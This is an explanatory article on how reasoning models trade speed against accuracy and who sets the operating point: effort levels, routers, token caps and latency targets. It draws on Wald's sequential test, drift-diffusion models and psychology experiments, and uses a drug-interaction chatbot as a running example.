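# Speed-accuracy tradeoffs in deployed reasoning models and who should set them

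## Reasoning models and the choice between a fast answer and a better one

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate reasoning before it gives its answer. The same model can reason briefly or at length about the same question, so someone has to decide how long it should reason.

Suppose a man takes six regular medicines, including the blood thinner warfarin and the cholesterol drug simvastatin. His doctor has just added an antibiotic, clarithromycin, and he asks a chatbot whether it interacts with the others. After 3 seconds, the chatbot correctly replies that clarithromycin can strengthen the effect of warfarin and that he should ask for a blood test. When run for 90 seconds, the same model also warns that taking clarithromycin with simvastatin can cause serious muscle damage, and that doctors usually stop the simvastatin until the antibiotic course is over. A good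 model might well catch both interactions in 3 seconds, but the new drug has to be checked against six others, and a 3-second reply leaves little room for that.

### Between the question and the answer

Language models produce text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Hallie (2026), in *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, describes how Claude, the model family of the AI company Anthropic, generates them. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a likely one and appends it to the text so far. It then repeats the computation for the next token, so a 200-token reply takes 200 passes through the model.

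A conventional model starts its reply immediately, while a reasoning model first generates reasoning tokens, the text in which it works through the problem. For the man with the antibiotic, the model might list the six pairs of drugs, note how the body breaks down each drug, and return to a pair that looked harmless at first. All of this text becomes part of the input the model uses to generate its reply. The model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, don't change during this process.

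In *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, Raschka (2026) advises against taking the word "reasoning" literally. It means that a model outputs a step-by-step trace, not that it reasons as people do. Models learn to produce these traces in training. After the o1 model made the approach popular in 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a training method. DeepSeek gave a model mathematics and programming problems that software can mark, rewarded it for the final answer and its format, and ignored the intermediate text. With only that reward, the model began to write explanations, backtrack and correct its own mistakes.

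Reasoning takes time because each reasoning token requires another pass through the model. Latency is the time from sending a query to receiving the answer. Microsoft calculates it as the time to the first token plus the average time between tokens multiplied by the number of tokens that follow. According to a rule of thumb in OpenAI's *Latency optimization*, halving the output may halve the latency, while halving the prompt reduces it by only 1% to 5%.

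Inference-time compute, the computation a provider spends on answering a query and not on training the model, costs money as well as time. OpenAI's models generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens per query, and the company hides the raw reasoning but bills it as output. At 50 tokens per second, the 3-second reply has room for about 150 tokens and the 90-second reply for about 4,500. Based on the prices in OpenAI's *Fast mode*, GPT-5.6 Sol cost $20 per million output tokens at the standard rate in the autumn of 2026. The short reply would then cost about a third of a cent and the long one nine cents. Few people would object to paying nine cents for a warning about muscle damage, but a service that answers a million questions a day would pay $90,000 a day instead of $3,000.

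### The curve and the point on it

A system's speed-accuracy curve shows how accurate it is at each amount of time or computation. The curve typically climbs and then flattens, with some errors remaining however long the system runs. Past a certain length, more reasoning can make answers worse. Hallie writes that Anthropic watches for "overthinking" during training because it makes the model less effective. Training and hardware determine the curve for a given kind of question. For a question like "What is the capital of France?", the curve is flat from the start, so extra time doesn't improve accuracy.

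The operating point is the place on the curve at which someone runs the system. To choose between 3 seconds and 90, someone has to judge how bad the wait would be and how bad a missed drug interaction would be. Both depend on the man and his medicines, so the choice can't be made from the curve alone.

Choosing a model and choosing an effort level are different decisions, although both seem to improve the answer. The model determines the speed-accuracy curve, and the effort level determines how far along it to go. Hallie compares a strong model at low effort to five minutes with an expert, and a weaker model at high effort to an afternoon with a good generalist. The number of combinations grows quickly, and Raschka counted 72 configurations of GPT-5.6, from three models, six effort levels, two products and two speeds.

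Better technology can improve the tradeoff between speed and accuracy. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra got stronger results than earlier models in several evaluations, with substantially fewer output tokens and at a lower estimated cost per task. Faster hardware can also improve the tradeoff without any change to the model. *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (OpenAI, 2026) introduced a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras chips at up to 750 tokens per second, up to 14 times the standard speed. At 14 times the speed, the 90-second answer about the antibiotic would arrive in six or seven seconds.

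OpenAI presents this as speed that no longer requires giving up intelligence. That is fair for questions on which more reasoning would add little accuracy. On harder questions, faster chips improve both options, but the chatbot's operator still has to choose between them. The operator can deliver the old 90-second answer in under seven seconds, or keep the man waiting 90 seconds for an answer based on fourteen times as much reasoning.

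### Where the operating point gets set

Three parties can set the balance between speed and accuracy. The provider runs the model. The deployer builds it into a service, as a pharmacy chain does when it puts a chatbot on its website. The user asks the questions. One company can fill two of these roles. OpenAI, for example, both runs the model behind ChatGPT and makes the app. The three parties set the balance in seven places: training, the default effort, the effort menu, automatic routing, token caps, latency targets and stopping rules.

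An effort setting, such as low, medium or high, changes how much a model reasons without changing the model itself. Claude receives the effort level as input alongside the question, and Hallie explains that Claude learned in training how thorough to be at each level. The provider therefore fixed how much checking Claude does at "high" before the man typed his question.

A request that doesn't specify an effort level runs at the default, which is medium for several of OpenAI's models. Hallie recommends the default for most tasks because it matches "what most people would want to spend on a task". That is a sensible aim for a setting that has to serve everybody, but a question about warfarin may need more effort than most tasks because a wrong answer could cause serious harm.

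The effort menu allows choices other than the default, within limits the provider sets. OpenAI offers developers levels from none to max, but not every model supports the full range. GPT-6 Astra, for example, rejects requests for no reasoning. OpenAI bases its advice on which level to use largely on the type of product and the difficulty of the task. It lists customer support and chat assistants under low, and recommends high where quality matters more than latency. A pharmacy chain's chatbot could fit both descriptions, because it is a customer support product whose users may ask questions that need a good answer more than a fast one.

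Ordinary users have fewer options. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a slider for paying subscribers and a Think button for everyone else. The slider's highest setting depends on the subscription. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, Plus subscribers get Medium and High, while Extra High requires a more expensive plan or a business account. Longer reasoning can also count against usage limits. Anthropic measures its chat users' limits in tokens, so a user who asks for more effort on one question has less left for the next.

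Automatic routers make this choice for the user by sending each query to one of several models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) described a router that chose between a fast model and a deeper reasoning model based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and any explicit request to think hard. ChatGPT has since moved partly back towards manual control. OpenAI notes that on the Plus and Pro plans, a request to "think harder" no longer raises the thinking level, although the system can still switch models for safety. Deployers can also rent routers. By default, Microsoft's router picks the cheapest model whose expected quality is within a small range of the best, for example 1% to 2%. Usage limits can also determine which model answers. When a subscriber on the $200 plan exhausts the weekly allowance for GPT-6 Pro, OpenAI moves the conversation to GPT-5.6 at medium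 effort, so the same question can get a different balance of speed and accuracy later in the week.

A token cap is a blunter control that cuts generation off at a fixed length, even if the model hasn't finished. OpenAI warns that a response can hit the cap before any visible text appears, so the developer pays for the reasoning and receives no answer. It suggests that newcomers reserve at least 25,000 tokens. A deployer that sets a tight cap to save money therefore needs a fallback, a preset action for when no valid answer arrives in time.

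A latency target, the response time a service aims to meet for a stated share of requests, sets the tradeoff indirectly. A deployer that promises replies within five seconds has ruled out the 90-second answer, even if nobody was thinking about medicines when they made the promise. Paying for speed relaxes the constraint somewhat. OpenAI sells faster processing at a higher price per token, and some large customers can receive credits when it misses the agreed latency. But it reserves the right to return requests to standard speed when a customer's traffic rises too quickly, which is when the deployer may be struggling to meet its own target.

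The last of the seven, a stopping rule, determines whether the system answers now or continues, based on what has happened so far. An engineer might have the system stop once its draft answer has stayed the same through several rounds of checking. Unlike a token cap, a stopping rule can let a hard question run longer than an easy one. Models also learn something similar in training. Hallie gives the example of a debugging plan with three hypotheses, where Claude typically skips the other two once the first check has found the bug.

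### What makes a query high-stakes

A query is high-stakes when a wrong or late answer can do serious harm. Microsoft, for example, recommends its router's Quality mode for critical tasks such as legal review and medical summaries. In these tasks, as in the case of the man with the antibiotic, the main danger is a wrong answer, and waiting a minute does almost no harm.

For other queries, the delay itself does harm. A parent whose child has just swallowed a handful of warfarin tablets needs to be told immediately to call the emergency services or a poison line. A fuller account of anticoagulant poisoning 90 seconds later is worth less, even if it is more accurate. Engineers face a milder version of this problem when a critical system fails. OpenAI lists such outages among the main uses of its fastest service, along with spotting suspicious transactions while conditions are still changing.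 In cases like the parent's, the best response may be to abstain, either by declining to answer or by handing the query to a person or a stronger system.

Stakes and difficulty are easy to confuse. The safe daily dose of paracetamol is a simple question, but a wrong answer could do serious harm, while a chess problem can be very hard and have no consequences. Automatic controls respond mostly to difficulty. The published list of signals for the GPT-5 router included complexity but not possible harm, though the type of conversation may have served as a rough proxy for harm. The stakes can also be unclear from a query's wording, since a pharmacy student revising for an exam could type the same question as the man with the seven medicines.

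The man also cannot easily tell that he needed the longer answer. His 3-second reply contained a true and useful warning, but nothing in it indicated that an interaction had been left out.

### From reaction times to reasoning models

Psychologists were measuring this trade-off long before language models existed. In 1911 V. A. C. Henmon showed people two lines of slightly different length and had them press a button to indicate which was longer. When he sorted the answers by response time, accuracy varied with time in an orderly way. A 1922 dissertation called this the "speed-accuracy relation", but few researchers studied it for almost three decades afterward.

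Work in statistics revived the study of the speed-accuracy tradeoff. In the 1940s Abraham Wald and Alan Turing independently developed methods for making decisions from evidence that comes in piece by piece. An inspector who tests items from a batch one at a time can stop as soon as the results are clear enough, and usually needs far fewer tests than an inspector who fixes the number in advance. In 1960 Mervyn Stone applied the idea to human choice, with a model in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold. A higher threshold makes decisions slower but more accurate. Today's drift-diffusion models descend from Stone's model.

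The parallel with reasoning models is imperfect, because Henmon's subjects could keep looking at the lines, whereas a reasoning model without tools receives nothing new from outside while it runs. But one lesson from the laboratory carries over well, which is that a single average time and a single accuracy figure mix up ability with caution. Experimenters therefore learned to vary people's caution, with deadlines or with payments that favoured speed or accuracy, and to measure the whole curve of accuracy against time. A benchmark score for a reasoning model has the same defect when it is reported without the effort setting and the time taken, because it gives the accuracy at one point on the model's curve without showing where that point lies or what the rest of the curve looks like.

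## How an evidence threshold fixes speed and accuracy

Wald's sequential probability ratio test is a method for deciding from evidence that arrives piece by piece. In simple cases, one can calculate exactly how its threshold determines both the speed and the accuracy of the answers.

### Which coin is it?

A box holds equal numbers of two kinds of weighted coin. One kind lands heads two times in three, and the other lands tails two times in three. A player draws a coin, tosses it as often as she likes, and then has to name its kind.

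A head is twice as likely with the heads-weighted coin as with the other, so each head doubles the odds in favour of that coin and each tail halves them. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition, so each head adds log 2 to a running total and each tail subtracts log 2. This total, the log-likelihood ratio, measures how strongly the tosses so far favour one coin over the other. In Wald's sequential probability ratio test, the player keeps tossing until the total reaches an upper or a lower bound, then names the coin on that side.

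For these coins, the test amounts to stopping when heads or tails leads by a fixed number. The odds depend only on the lead, so 105 heads against 100 tails favour the heads-weighted coin by 32 to 1, just as five heads in a row do, even though the longer record looks much less convincing.

*A Simple Geometric Proof of the Optimality of the Sequential Probability Ratio* (Pabbaraju, Valiant and Verma, 2025) gives exact formulas for this kind of problem. If the player stops at a lead of c, her error rate with these coins is 1/(1 + 2^c). A lead of five means odds of 32 to 1, so she is wrong one time in 33, or 3.0% of the time, whether she stopped after five tosses or fifty-one.

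The average number of tosses follows from Wald's identity, under which the average final lead equals the average number of tosses multiplied by the average change in the lead per toss. Each toss moves the lead one step towards the right answer with probability 2/3 and one step away with probability 1/3, so the average change is 1/3 of a step towards the right answer. With a threshold of five, the player finishes five steps ahead on the right side with probability 32/33 and five ahead on the wrong side with probability 1/33, for an average final lead of 4.7. Dividing 4.7 by 1/3 gives 14.1 tosses.

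A lead of two would take 3.6 tosses on average and be wrong 20% of the time, while a lead of three would take 7 tosses on average and be wrong 11.1% of the time. The player can't choose her speed and accuracy separately, because the lead she requires determines both.

She could instead decide on the number of tosses in advance and go with the majority. The MIT lecture notes *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003) show that she would then need 23 tosses to keep her error rate at or below 5%. If she stops at a lead of five, her error rate is lower and she needs only 14.1 tosses on average.

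### Wald's bounds and the optimality theorem

For most problems there is no formula as neat as the one for the coins, but Wald found bounds that apply far more widely. Let B be the likelihood ratio at which the player names the heads-weighted coin, and A the much smaller ratio at which she names the other. Write α for the chance that she says "heads-weighted" when the coin is tails-weighted, and β for the chance of the opposite mistake. Then

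α ≤ (1 − β)/B and β ≤ A(1 − α).

Every sequence of tosses that ends at the upper bound is at least B times as probable with the heads-weighted coin as with the tails-weighted one. The probabilities of all these sequences add up to 1 − β for the heads-weighted coin and α for the tails-weighted one, so 1 − β must be at least B times α. The same argument proves the second bound.

To keep both error rates at 5%, the player would set B to 0.95/0.05 = 19 and A to 1/19. With these coins, the ratio only takes values such as 8, 16 and 32, so it skips 19 and she stops at 32. This overshoot lowers her actual error rate to 3.0%. Wald's inequalities become equalities when the evidence always lands exactly on the bound.

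Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that any test, sequential or not, whose two error rates are no higher than those of the sequential probability ratio test needs at least as many observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. *The sequential probability ratio test* describes this result as unexpectedly strong, since one might have thought that a test could use fewer tosses on one coin by using more on the other. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test*, the test saves 50% or more of the observations a fixed-length test needs in many cases.

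Pabbaraju and colleagues use a grid to prove the result for coins. Each square represents a possible count of heads and tails, and its colour shows whether the strategy stops there and, if so, which coin it names. They then turn an arbitrary strategy into the fixed-lead rule through a series of local changes, without any real increase in the combined penalty for errors and tosses. The best lead depends on the size of the penalty for a toss relative to the penalty for an error.

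The theorem requires that the observations be independent and come from the same distribution, and that each of the two hypotheses specify that distribution completely. In the coin example, the player has to know that the coin lands heads either two times in three or one time in three.

Suppose someone slips a fair coin into the box. With no steady drift towards either bound, the player needs 25 tosses on average to reach a lead of five, more than the 23 of the fixed plan. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics notes that this can happen whenever the truth lies between the two hypotheses. Gary Lorden later designed a test for that situation, which runs two one-sided tests side by side and stops when either finishes.

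Wald's bounds on the error rates still hold when observations depend on each other, as long as the tester calculates the likelihood ratio correctly, which can be hard. But the formulas for the average number of observations fail. This matters for any comparison with reasoning models, because each reasoning token depends on the ones before it.

### From tosses to continuous evidence

Now suppose that the tosses come faster and faster and that each one counts for less. In the limit, the jagged path of the lead becomes a continuous random path. Bogacz, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, derive the drift-diffusion model from the sequential test in this way. If x is the evidence so far, counted as positive when it favours the correct answer, then

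dx = v dt + s dW.

In a short time dt, the evidence x changes by v dt on average, and random noise, s dW, moves it up or down. The process stops when x reaches +a, which gives the correct answer, or −a, which gives the wrong one.

The drift v is the average rate at which evidence moves towards the correct answer. It is high when the question is easy or the decider is good at it. The noise s is the size of the random fluctuations in the evidence. Ignoring the bounds, the evidence after time t has an average of vt and a standard deviation of s√t. Waiting four times as long makes the average four times as large but the standard deviation only twice as large, so extra time improves accuracy.

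The threshold a is the amount of evidence a decider requires before answering. The decider can change it without becoming better at the task. Changing the threshold moves the operating point along the same speed-accuracy curve, whereas changing the drift produces a new curve, as changing the model does.

The model's last two quantities are the starting point and non-decision time. The starting point is zero when both answers are equally likely beforehand, and otherwise is closer to the likelier one. If two thirds of the coins in the box were heads-weighted, the odds before the first toss would be 2 to 1. That is worth exactly one head, so the player should start with heads one ahead. Non-decision time is the part of the response time not spent weighing evidence. In the laboratory, it covers seeing the stimulus and pressing the button. For a chatbot, the equivalent is the time a query spends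 travelling over the network and waiting in a queue.

With a neutral starting point, Bogacz and colleagues give two formulas:

error rate = 1/(1 + exp(2va/s²))

mean decision time = (a/v) tanh(va/s²)

The error formula is the coin formula in continuous form. When the evidence reaches the threshold, the log odds are 2va/s², so the odds are exp(2va/s²) to 1. The time formula again comes from Wald's identity. The share of correct answers minus the share of errors is tanh(va/s²). Multiplying this by the threshold a gives the average evidence at the end, and dividing that by the drift v gives the average time.

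With v = s = 1 and time in arbitrary units, a threshold of 0.5 gives 26.9% errors in an average of 0.23 units. Raising the threshold to 1 lowers the error rate to 11.9% and increases the average time to 0.76 units. At a threshold of 2, the error rate is 1.8% and the average time is 1.93 units. The first 0.53 extra units of time remove 15 percentage points of error, while the next 1.17 remove only 10. Raising the threshold to 4 would take about two more units and could remove at most the remaining 1.8 points.

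In this simple version, errors shrink towards zero if the decider waits long enough. Real speed-accuracy curves usually level off sooner, partly because drift differs between questions. The psychologist Roger Ratcliff added this variation to the model in 1978. Suppose drift averages 1 across a set of questions, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Drift is then negative on about 2.3% of them, so the evidence leads towards the wrong answer. More time makes the decider more confident on those questions but no more correct. They form an error floor, the share of questions the decider gets wrong however long it thinks.

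### A threshold against a fixed time limit

An alternative to the threshold is to give every question the same amount of time. Experimenters do this by having people watch a stimulus and answer as soon as they get a signal. The decider then picks whichever side the evidence favours, and the accuracy after time T is Φ(v√T/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

With v = s = 1, a threshold of 1 gives 88.1% accuracy in 0.76 units on average. A fixed limit must be 1.39 units to match that accuracy, and every case takes the full 1.39. The gap widens as the required accuracy rises. For 98.2% accuracy, the fixed limit must be 4.40 units, while a threshold takes 1.93 on average. At very high accuracies, the ratio of the fixed limit to the average time with a threshold approaches four to one.

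Suppose the player commits to 23 tosses of each coin. The first coin gives 17 heads and 6 tails, so the odds are 2,048 to 1. The second gives 12 heads and 11 tails, so the odds are only 2 to 1, but she has to answer anyway. With an evidence threshold, she would have stopped well before 23 tosses on the first coin and kept tossing the second.

This advantage exists even when all questions are equally hard, because luck alone makes the evidence clearer in some cases than in others. When difficulty varies, a threshold also allows more time for the harder questions. Suppose half the questions are easy, with a drift of 2, and half are hard, with a drift of 0.5. With a threshold of 1, the average easy question takes 0.48 units of time and the average hard one takes 0.92. Overall, 85.7% of the answers are right and the average time is 0.70 units. A uniform time limit would have to be about 1.39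 units, twice as long, to reach the same accuracy.

The error rate is still higher on hard questions, at 26.9% compared with 1.8% on easy ones. A fixed amount of evidence guarantees a fixed error rate only if the decider knows how reliable the evidence is. The Wald-Wolfowitz theorem doesn't cover a mixture of easy and hard questions like this one. Some versions of the model lower the threshold over time, so that the decider eventually gives up on a question it is making no progress on.

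The clear advantage of a fixed limit is that everyone knows when the answer will come. A threshold produces many quick decisions and a long tail of slow ones. In the example with 88.1% accuracy, half of the cases finish within 0.6 units, but about one in eight is still undecided at 1.39 units, when the fixed limit would have delivered every answer. A short average time would not help the parent whose child has swallowed warfarin tablets if theirs were one of the slow cases.

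### What people do when told to hurry

The drift-diffusion model predicts that a person asked to answer faster will lower the threshold, while the drift, which depends on the task and the person's ability, stays the same. Psychologists call this selective influence.

People seem to gather evidence roughly as Wald's test prescribes. *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) describes a 1958 experiment by Becker that is similar to the coin problem. Participants saw a series of lettered cards and had to work out which of two or more packs the cards came from. One pack might contain two Ps for every Q, and another equal numbers of each. Participants could look at as many cards as they wanted, and their choices approximately matched Wald's predictions.

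Fitts used a points system to change how cautious people were. Participants earned a point for each answer that was both fast and correct. To encourage speed, he deducted 0.5 points for a slow correct answer and only 0.1 for a fast wrong one. To encourage accuracy, he swapped the two penalties. People became faster or more accurate accordingly, without being told to.

A rival explanation was that people who hurry guess more often. On this view, a set of answers with 75% accuracy might be half careful answers and half coin flips. To test this, Reed made participants wait for a signal before responding, which ruled out fast guesses. Accuracy still rose with the time allowed, so people were using partial evidence. Heitz concludes that evidence-accumulation models have become the dominant account, partly because they predict whole distributions of response times as well as the averages. Many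 of these models explain the effect of hurrying by a change in threshold alone.

Neural recordings from monkeys support this idea. Bogacz and colleagues describe experiments in which monkeys watched moving dots and reported the direction by looking towards one of two targets. Activity rose in the neurons associated with each target, usually faster for the correct one, and the monkey made its choice when the firing rate reached a fixed level.

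More demanding tests have complicated this account. In *Qualitative speed-accuracy tradeoff effects that cannot be explained by the diffusion model*, Rafiei and Rahnev (2021) had 20 people judge which way a striped patch was tilted, 5,000 times each. They used five levels of contrast and five levels of time pressure, from none to so much that people did little better than chance. A model in which only the threshold changed with time pressure reproduced the average speed-accuracy curves fairly well, except under the most extreme pressure. It did not reproduce finer details, such as whether errors were slower or faster than correct answers.

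When Rafiei and Rahnev let every parameter in the model vary, time pressure changed the estimated drift slightly more than the threshold, with standardised effects of 2.89 and 2.45, both very large. If that is right, people in a hurry demand less evidence and extract worse evidence.

The same experiment is relevant to the first section's objection that a reasoning model without tools receives nothing new while it thinks. The patch was on the screen for only 33 milliseconds, so people who took longer were working with what they had already seen, and they were still more accurate.

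*Support for the Time-Varying Drift Rate Model of Perceptual Discrimination* (2024) reviews several other studies, which disagree about which quantities change. In a colour task, Voss and colleagues found that instructions to hurry affected the threshold and the non-decision time but not the drift, while Starns and colleagues found effects on all three in a memory task. *Vision for the blind* (2020) calls the lower drift the most challenging of these findings, because nothing in the model explains why requiring less evidence should make the evidence worse.

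One possible explanation is that drift changes within a decision. If the evidence is poor at first and improves as the brain processes the image, people who stop early will have used mostly poor evidence, and fitting a constant-drift model to their decisions will give a lower drift. *"Reliable organisms from unreliable components" revisited* (2023) reports that Smith and Lilburn reanalysed one disputed data set with a model in which drift changes this way, and that it fitted well. People could then still be adjusting the threshold, but the simple formulas would give the wrong estimate of how much accuracy they lose by hurrying.

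Brain recordings also fit the model only partly. Heitz and Schall trained monkeys to search a display under pressure for either speed or accuracy and recorded from an area that plans eye movements. Under speed pressure, the neurons started with higher activity, which is mathematically equivalent to a lower threshold. But they also responded more strongly to the images, and their activity at the moment of choice was higher, whereas the model predicts lower activity.

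All of these tasks take about a second or less, and answering a drug interaction question is very different from judging a striped patch. *A Spiking Neural Model of Decision Making and the Speed–Accuracy Trade-Off* (Duggins and Eliasmith, 2024) includes a slower task, using data from Fiedler and colleagues. Every half second, 55 participants saw whether one of two stocks had risen or fallen, and they chose when to stop and pick the better stock. They earned more by making more correct choices in the time available. Most put too much weight on accuracy and collected more evidence than was worth the time. The plain drift-diffusion model could fit how long people took but performed poorly overall. A simulated network of neurons that added a step for comparing the options did better.

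*Thinking fast, slow, and everywhere in between in humans and language models* (Prystawski and Goodman, 2025) comes closest to studying step-by-step reasoning. Participants learned how each of five lights in a chain affected its neighbour, then predicted one light from another, sometimes several links away. Half of them had five seconds per question. The researchers expected this group to handle questions about neighbouring lights but perform at chance on distant ones, because they would have no time to reason through the chain.

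Instead, accuracy dropped at every distance, including for neighbouring lights. This suggests that people under pressure still went through the steps but made more errors at each one. In Prystawski and Goodman's model of the task, where two errors cancel out, a 10% error rate per step gives 70% accuracy over four steps, and a 20% error rate gives 56%, barely better than guessing. People in a hurry may lower a threshold at each step, not just once at the end, but the experiment can't confirm this because it measured only the final answers.

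### More than two possible answers

Wald's test and the formulas above apply to choices between two answers. With more options, the obvious extension is to keep a total of the evidence for each and stop when the highest total is far enough above the second highest. This rule is close to optimal when the required error rate is very low, but in general no equally simple rule is exactly optimal.

The same lead also leaves a higher chance of error when there are more alternatives. If the leading answer has odds of 32 to 1 against a single alternative, the chance of error is 3.0%. If it has those odds against each of three alternatives, the chance of error is 3 in 35, or 8.6%.

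Many real questions contain several smaller ones. The man who asked about clarithromycin needs six yes-or-no answers, one for each of his regular medicines. If each check were as hard as naming one of the weighted coins, and the errors were independent, a lead of five on each check would leave a 17% chance of at least one mistake in the reply. Bringing that below 3% would require a lead of eight, which would raise the average check from 14 tosses to 24.

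## How much waiting a costly mistake justifies

In the drift-diffusion model, the threshold determines both how long a decider takes and how often it is wrong. Whoever chooses the threshold has to weigh waiting against mistakes, which means measuring both on the same scale.

### Pricing a mistake in waiting time

One way to do this is to express the cost of an error as a length of time. Let L be the longest wait a person would accept to turn one wrong answer into a right one. The expected cost of a query is then

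cost = mean decision time + L × error rate.

Bogacz and colleagues call this cost the Bayes risk. Wald and Wolfowitz used it in proving that the sequential test is optimal, and the psychologist Ward Edwards worked out in 1965 which threshold minimises it. With drift and noise both equal to 1, the best threshold a satisfies

L = 2a + sinh(2a).

Raising the threshold slightly increases the average decision time by tanh(a) + a/cosh²(a) per unit of increase and reduces the error rate by 1/(2cosh²(a)). At the best threshold, the harm from the extra time equals the benefit of fewer errors, so the first expression equals L times the second. Multiplying both sides by 2cosh²(a) gives the formula.

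| Cost of an error (L) | Best threshold | Error rate | Average time | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.34 | 6.4% | 1.17 | 1.81 |
| 100 | 2.62 | 0.53% | 2.59 | 3.12 |
| 1,000 | 3.80 | 0.05% | 3.79 | 4.30 |

Raising the stakes, L, from 10 to 1,000 makes the best waiting time only about three times as long, because errors fall exponentially as the threshold rises, while waiting time grows roughly in proportion to it. At high stakes, each tenfold rise in L adds about 1.15 units of waiting.

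Suppose one unit of time is ten seconds of a chatbot's reasoning. If a wrong answer would be as bad for the man with the antibiotic as waiting 100 seconds, the best average wait is 12 seconds. If the muscle damage would be as bad for him as waiting half a year, L is about 1.6 million units, and the best average wait is still only 75 seconds. These figures assume the ideal model, in which the error rate keeps falling towards zero as the wait gets longer.

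Setting L too low does much more damage than setting it too high. If the true L is 1,000 and the operator uses the best threshold for 10, the expected loss is 65 units instead of 4.3. The opposite mistake, treating a trivial query as a grave one, raises the expected loss from 1.8 units to 3.8.

Often the operator can't tell which queries are grave. The best single threshold is then the one for the average L. If one query in a hundred has an L of 1,000 and the rest have an L of 10, the average is 19.9, and the best threshold gives 3.0% errors in 1.64 units. But the error rate on the grave queries is then about 60 times what it would be if the operator could pick them out.

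L is the ratio of the harm from an error to the harm from a delay, so a grave error doesn't always justify a long wait. For the parent whose child has swallowed warfarin, a wrong answer could be fatal, but every second also matters. If both harms are a hundred times greater than for an ordinary query, L is the same and so is the best threshold.

People can find roughly the right threshold by trial and error. Bogacz and colleagues describe a 1989 experiment in which Myung and Busemeyer showed participants the results of one medical test after another until they chose a diagnosis. The participants' thresholds ended up close to the best value, but only after hundreds of trials. Trial and error works less well for grave queries, because a decider using the best threshold for an L of 1,000 makes only one mistake in about 2,000 answers.

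### Correct answers per hour

A busy service might prefer to maximise the number of correct answers it gives per hour. Psychologists call this the reward rate. It equals the share of correct answers divided by the average time per query, including the time not spent thinking. If each query takes up a fixed time D on top of the thinking, the best threshold (again with drift and noise equal to 1) satisfies

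exp(2a) − 1 = 2(D − a).

With D equal to one unit, the best threshold is 0.40, at which 31% of answers are wrong. At ten seconds per unit, the service gives about 313 answers an hour, 98 of them wrong. With the best threshold for an L of 1,000, it would give only 75 answers an hour but make a mistake about once every 26 hours.

If D shrinks towards zero, the best policy is to guess immediately. Half the guesses are wrong, but Bogacz and colleagues point out that the decider guesses so often that correct answers per hour keep rising.

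The reward rate is a reasonable goal for a service that tags holiday photographs, where every mistake does about the same small amount of harm. It is a poor goal for a pharmacy chatbot because it counts a missed drug interaction as one lost point, the same as a wrong answer about opening hours. Laboratory tasks have the same limitation. The Psychonomic Society's *Shrinking boundaries during sequences of sequential sampling* notes that experimenters can hardly reproduce the consequences of a wrong decision about a tiger in the jungle.

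Bogacz and colleagues also consider a modified reward rate, which subtracts a penalty for each error. This can protect the grave cases, but someone has to choose the size of the penalty, as with L. People seem to apply a penalty of their own. Maddox and Bohil suggested that participants aim somewhere between maximum reward and maximum accuracy, even when told to maximise reward.

### When to give up on a hard question

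The calculations so far assume that the decider knows how strong the evidence is. In the coin game, the player knew that each coin landed on its favoured side two times in three, so 105 heads against 100 tails were as strong evidence as five heads in a row.

Suppose now that she doesn't know how heavily the coin is weighted, and considers every weighting equally likely before the first toss. Five heads in a row make it 98% likely that the coin favours heads. After 105 heads and 100 tails, the probability is only 64%, because a nearly even split suggests that the coin is close to fair. Many more tosses might barely change her mind, so she may do better to stop tossing and name the more likely side.

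In *The Cost of Accumulating Evidence in Perceptual Decision Making*, Drugowitsch, Moreno-Bote and colleagues calculated the best rule for when to stop gathering evidence and answer. They worked backwards from a distant final moment, comparing the value of answering at each point with the value of waiting for a little more evidence. When the strength of the evidence is the same on every trial and each second of waiting carries the same penalty, the decider should always require the same confidence before answering. When the strength varies and the decider doesn't know it in advance, the required confidence should fall over time towards 50%. It should fall faster if the questions are harder overall or if the penalty per second rises during the wait.

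People do appear to lower their thresholds in this way. In *Incorporation of a Cost of Deliberation Time in Perceptual Decision Making* (Kira, Zylberberg and Shadlen, 2025), four people judged the direction of moving dots, gaining a point for each correct answer and losing one for each error. Halfway through, without telling the participants, the researchers began to cancel a small share of trials if the participant was slow. The participants became faster and less accurate. Their estimated thresholds had already been falling within each trial, and now fell more steeply. With four participants, the study shows that people can make this adjustment, but not how common it is.

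How quickly the threshold should fall depends on what a long wait implies about the stakes. Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2018), in *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices*, study someone choosing between two options of unknown value, such as two dishes for lunch. They give two reasons for lowering the threshold over time. The first is that new evidence changes a well-informed person's beliefs less and less. The second is that someone who is still undecided after a long time is probably choosing between dishes that are about equally good, so picking the wrong one would matter very little.

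Only the first reason applies to a drug interaction, because muscle damage is just as serious however long a chatbot takes to decide whether it is likely. The threshold should therefore fall more slowly than it does for the lunch. In the long run, the lunch threshold falls in proportion to 1/t and the fixed-stakes threshold in proportion to 1/√t, so a fourfold increase in elapsed time cuts the lunch threshold to a quarter and the fixed-stakes threshold to a half. An operator who tunes a give-up rule on everyday questions could cause the model to stop too early on medical ones.

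Fudenberg and colleagues also prove that if someone follows the best rule and starts with correct beliefs about the mix of questions, their slower decisions are less accurate on average. Their quick decisions are mostly on easy questions or ones where the evidence happened to be clear. If a chatbot followed such a rule, a long wait would be a reason to trust its answer less, even though stopping it earlier on the same question would have made the answer worse.

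Bogacz and colleagues use a formula that Edwards derived to show that, when the decision-maker knows how difficult the question is, the best average wait is never more than about 13.6% of L. The longest waits are best for questions of middling difficulty, where the error rate is about 13.5%. It is best to stop sooner on harder questions, and to guess immediately when the evidence is pure noise.

### Why accuracy has a ceiling

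On some questions, longer reasoning only strengthens a wrong conclusion. If a chatbot's reasoning relies on a mistake about how the body breaks down simvastatin, each further step based on that mistake can raise its confidence that the combination is safe. In the drift-diffusion model, these questions have negative drift.

Suppose that drift varies between questions along a normal curve, with mean m and standard deviation d. If the decider answers every question at time T, this variation adds to the noise s in the evidence, and the overall accuracy is

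Φ(m/√(d² + s²/T)).

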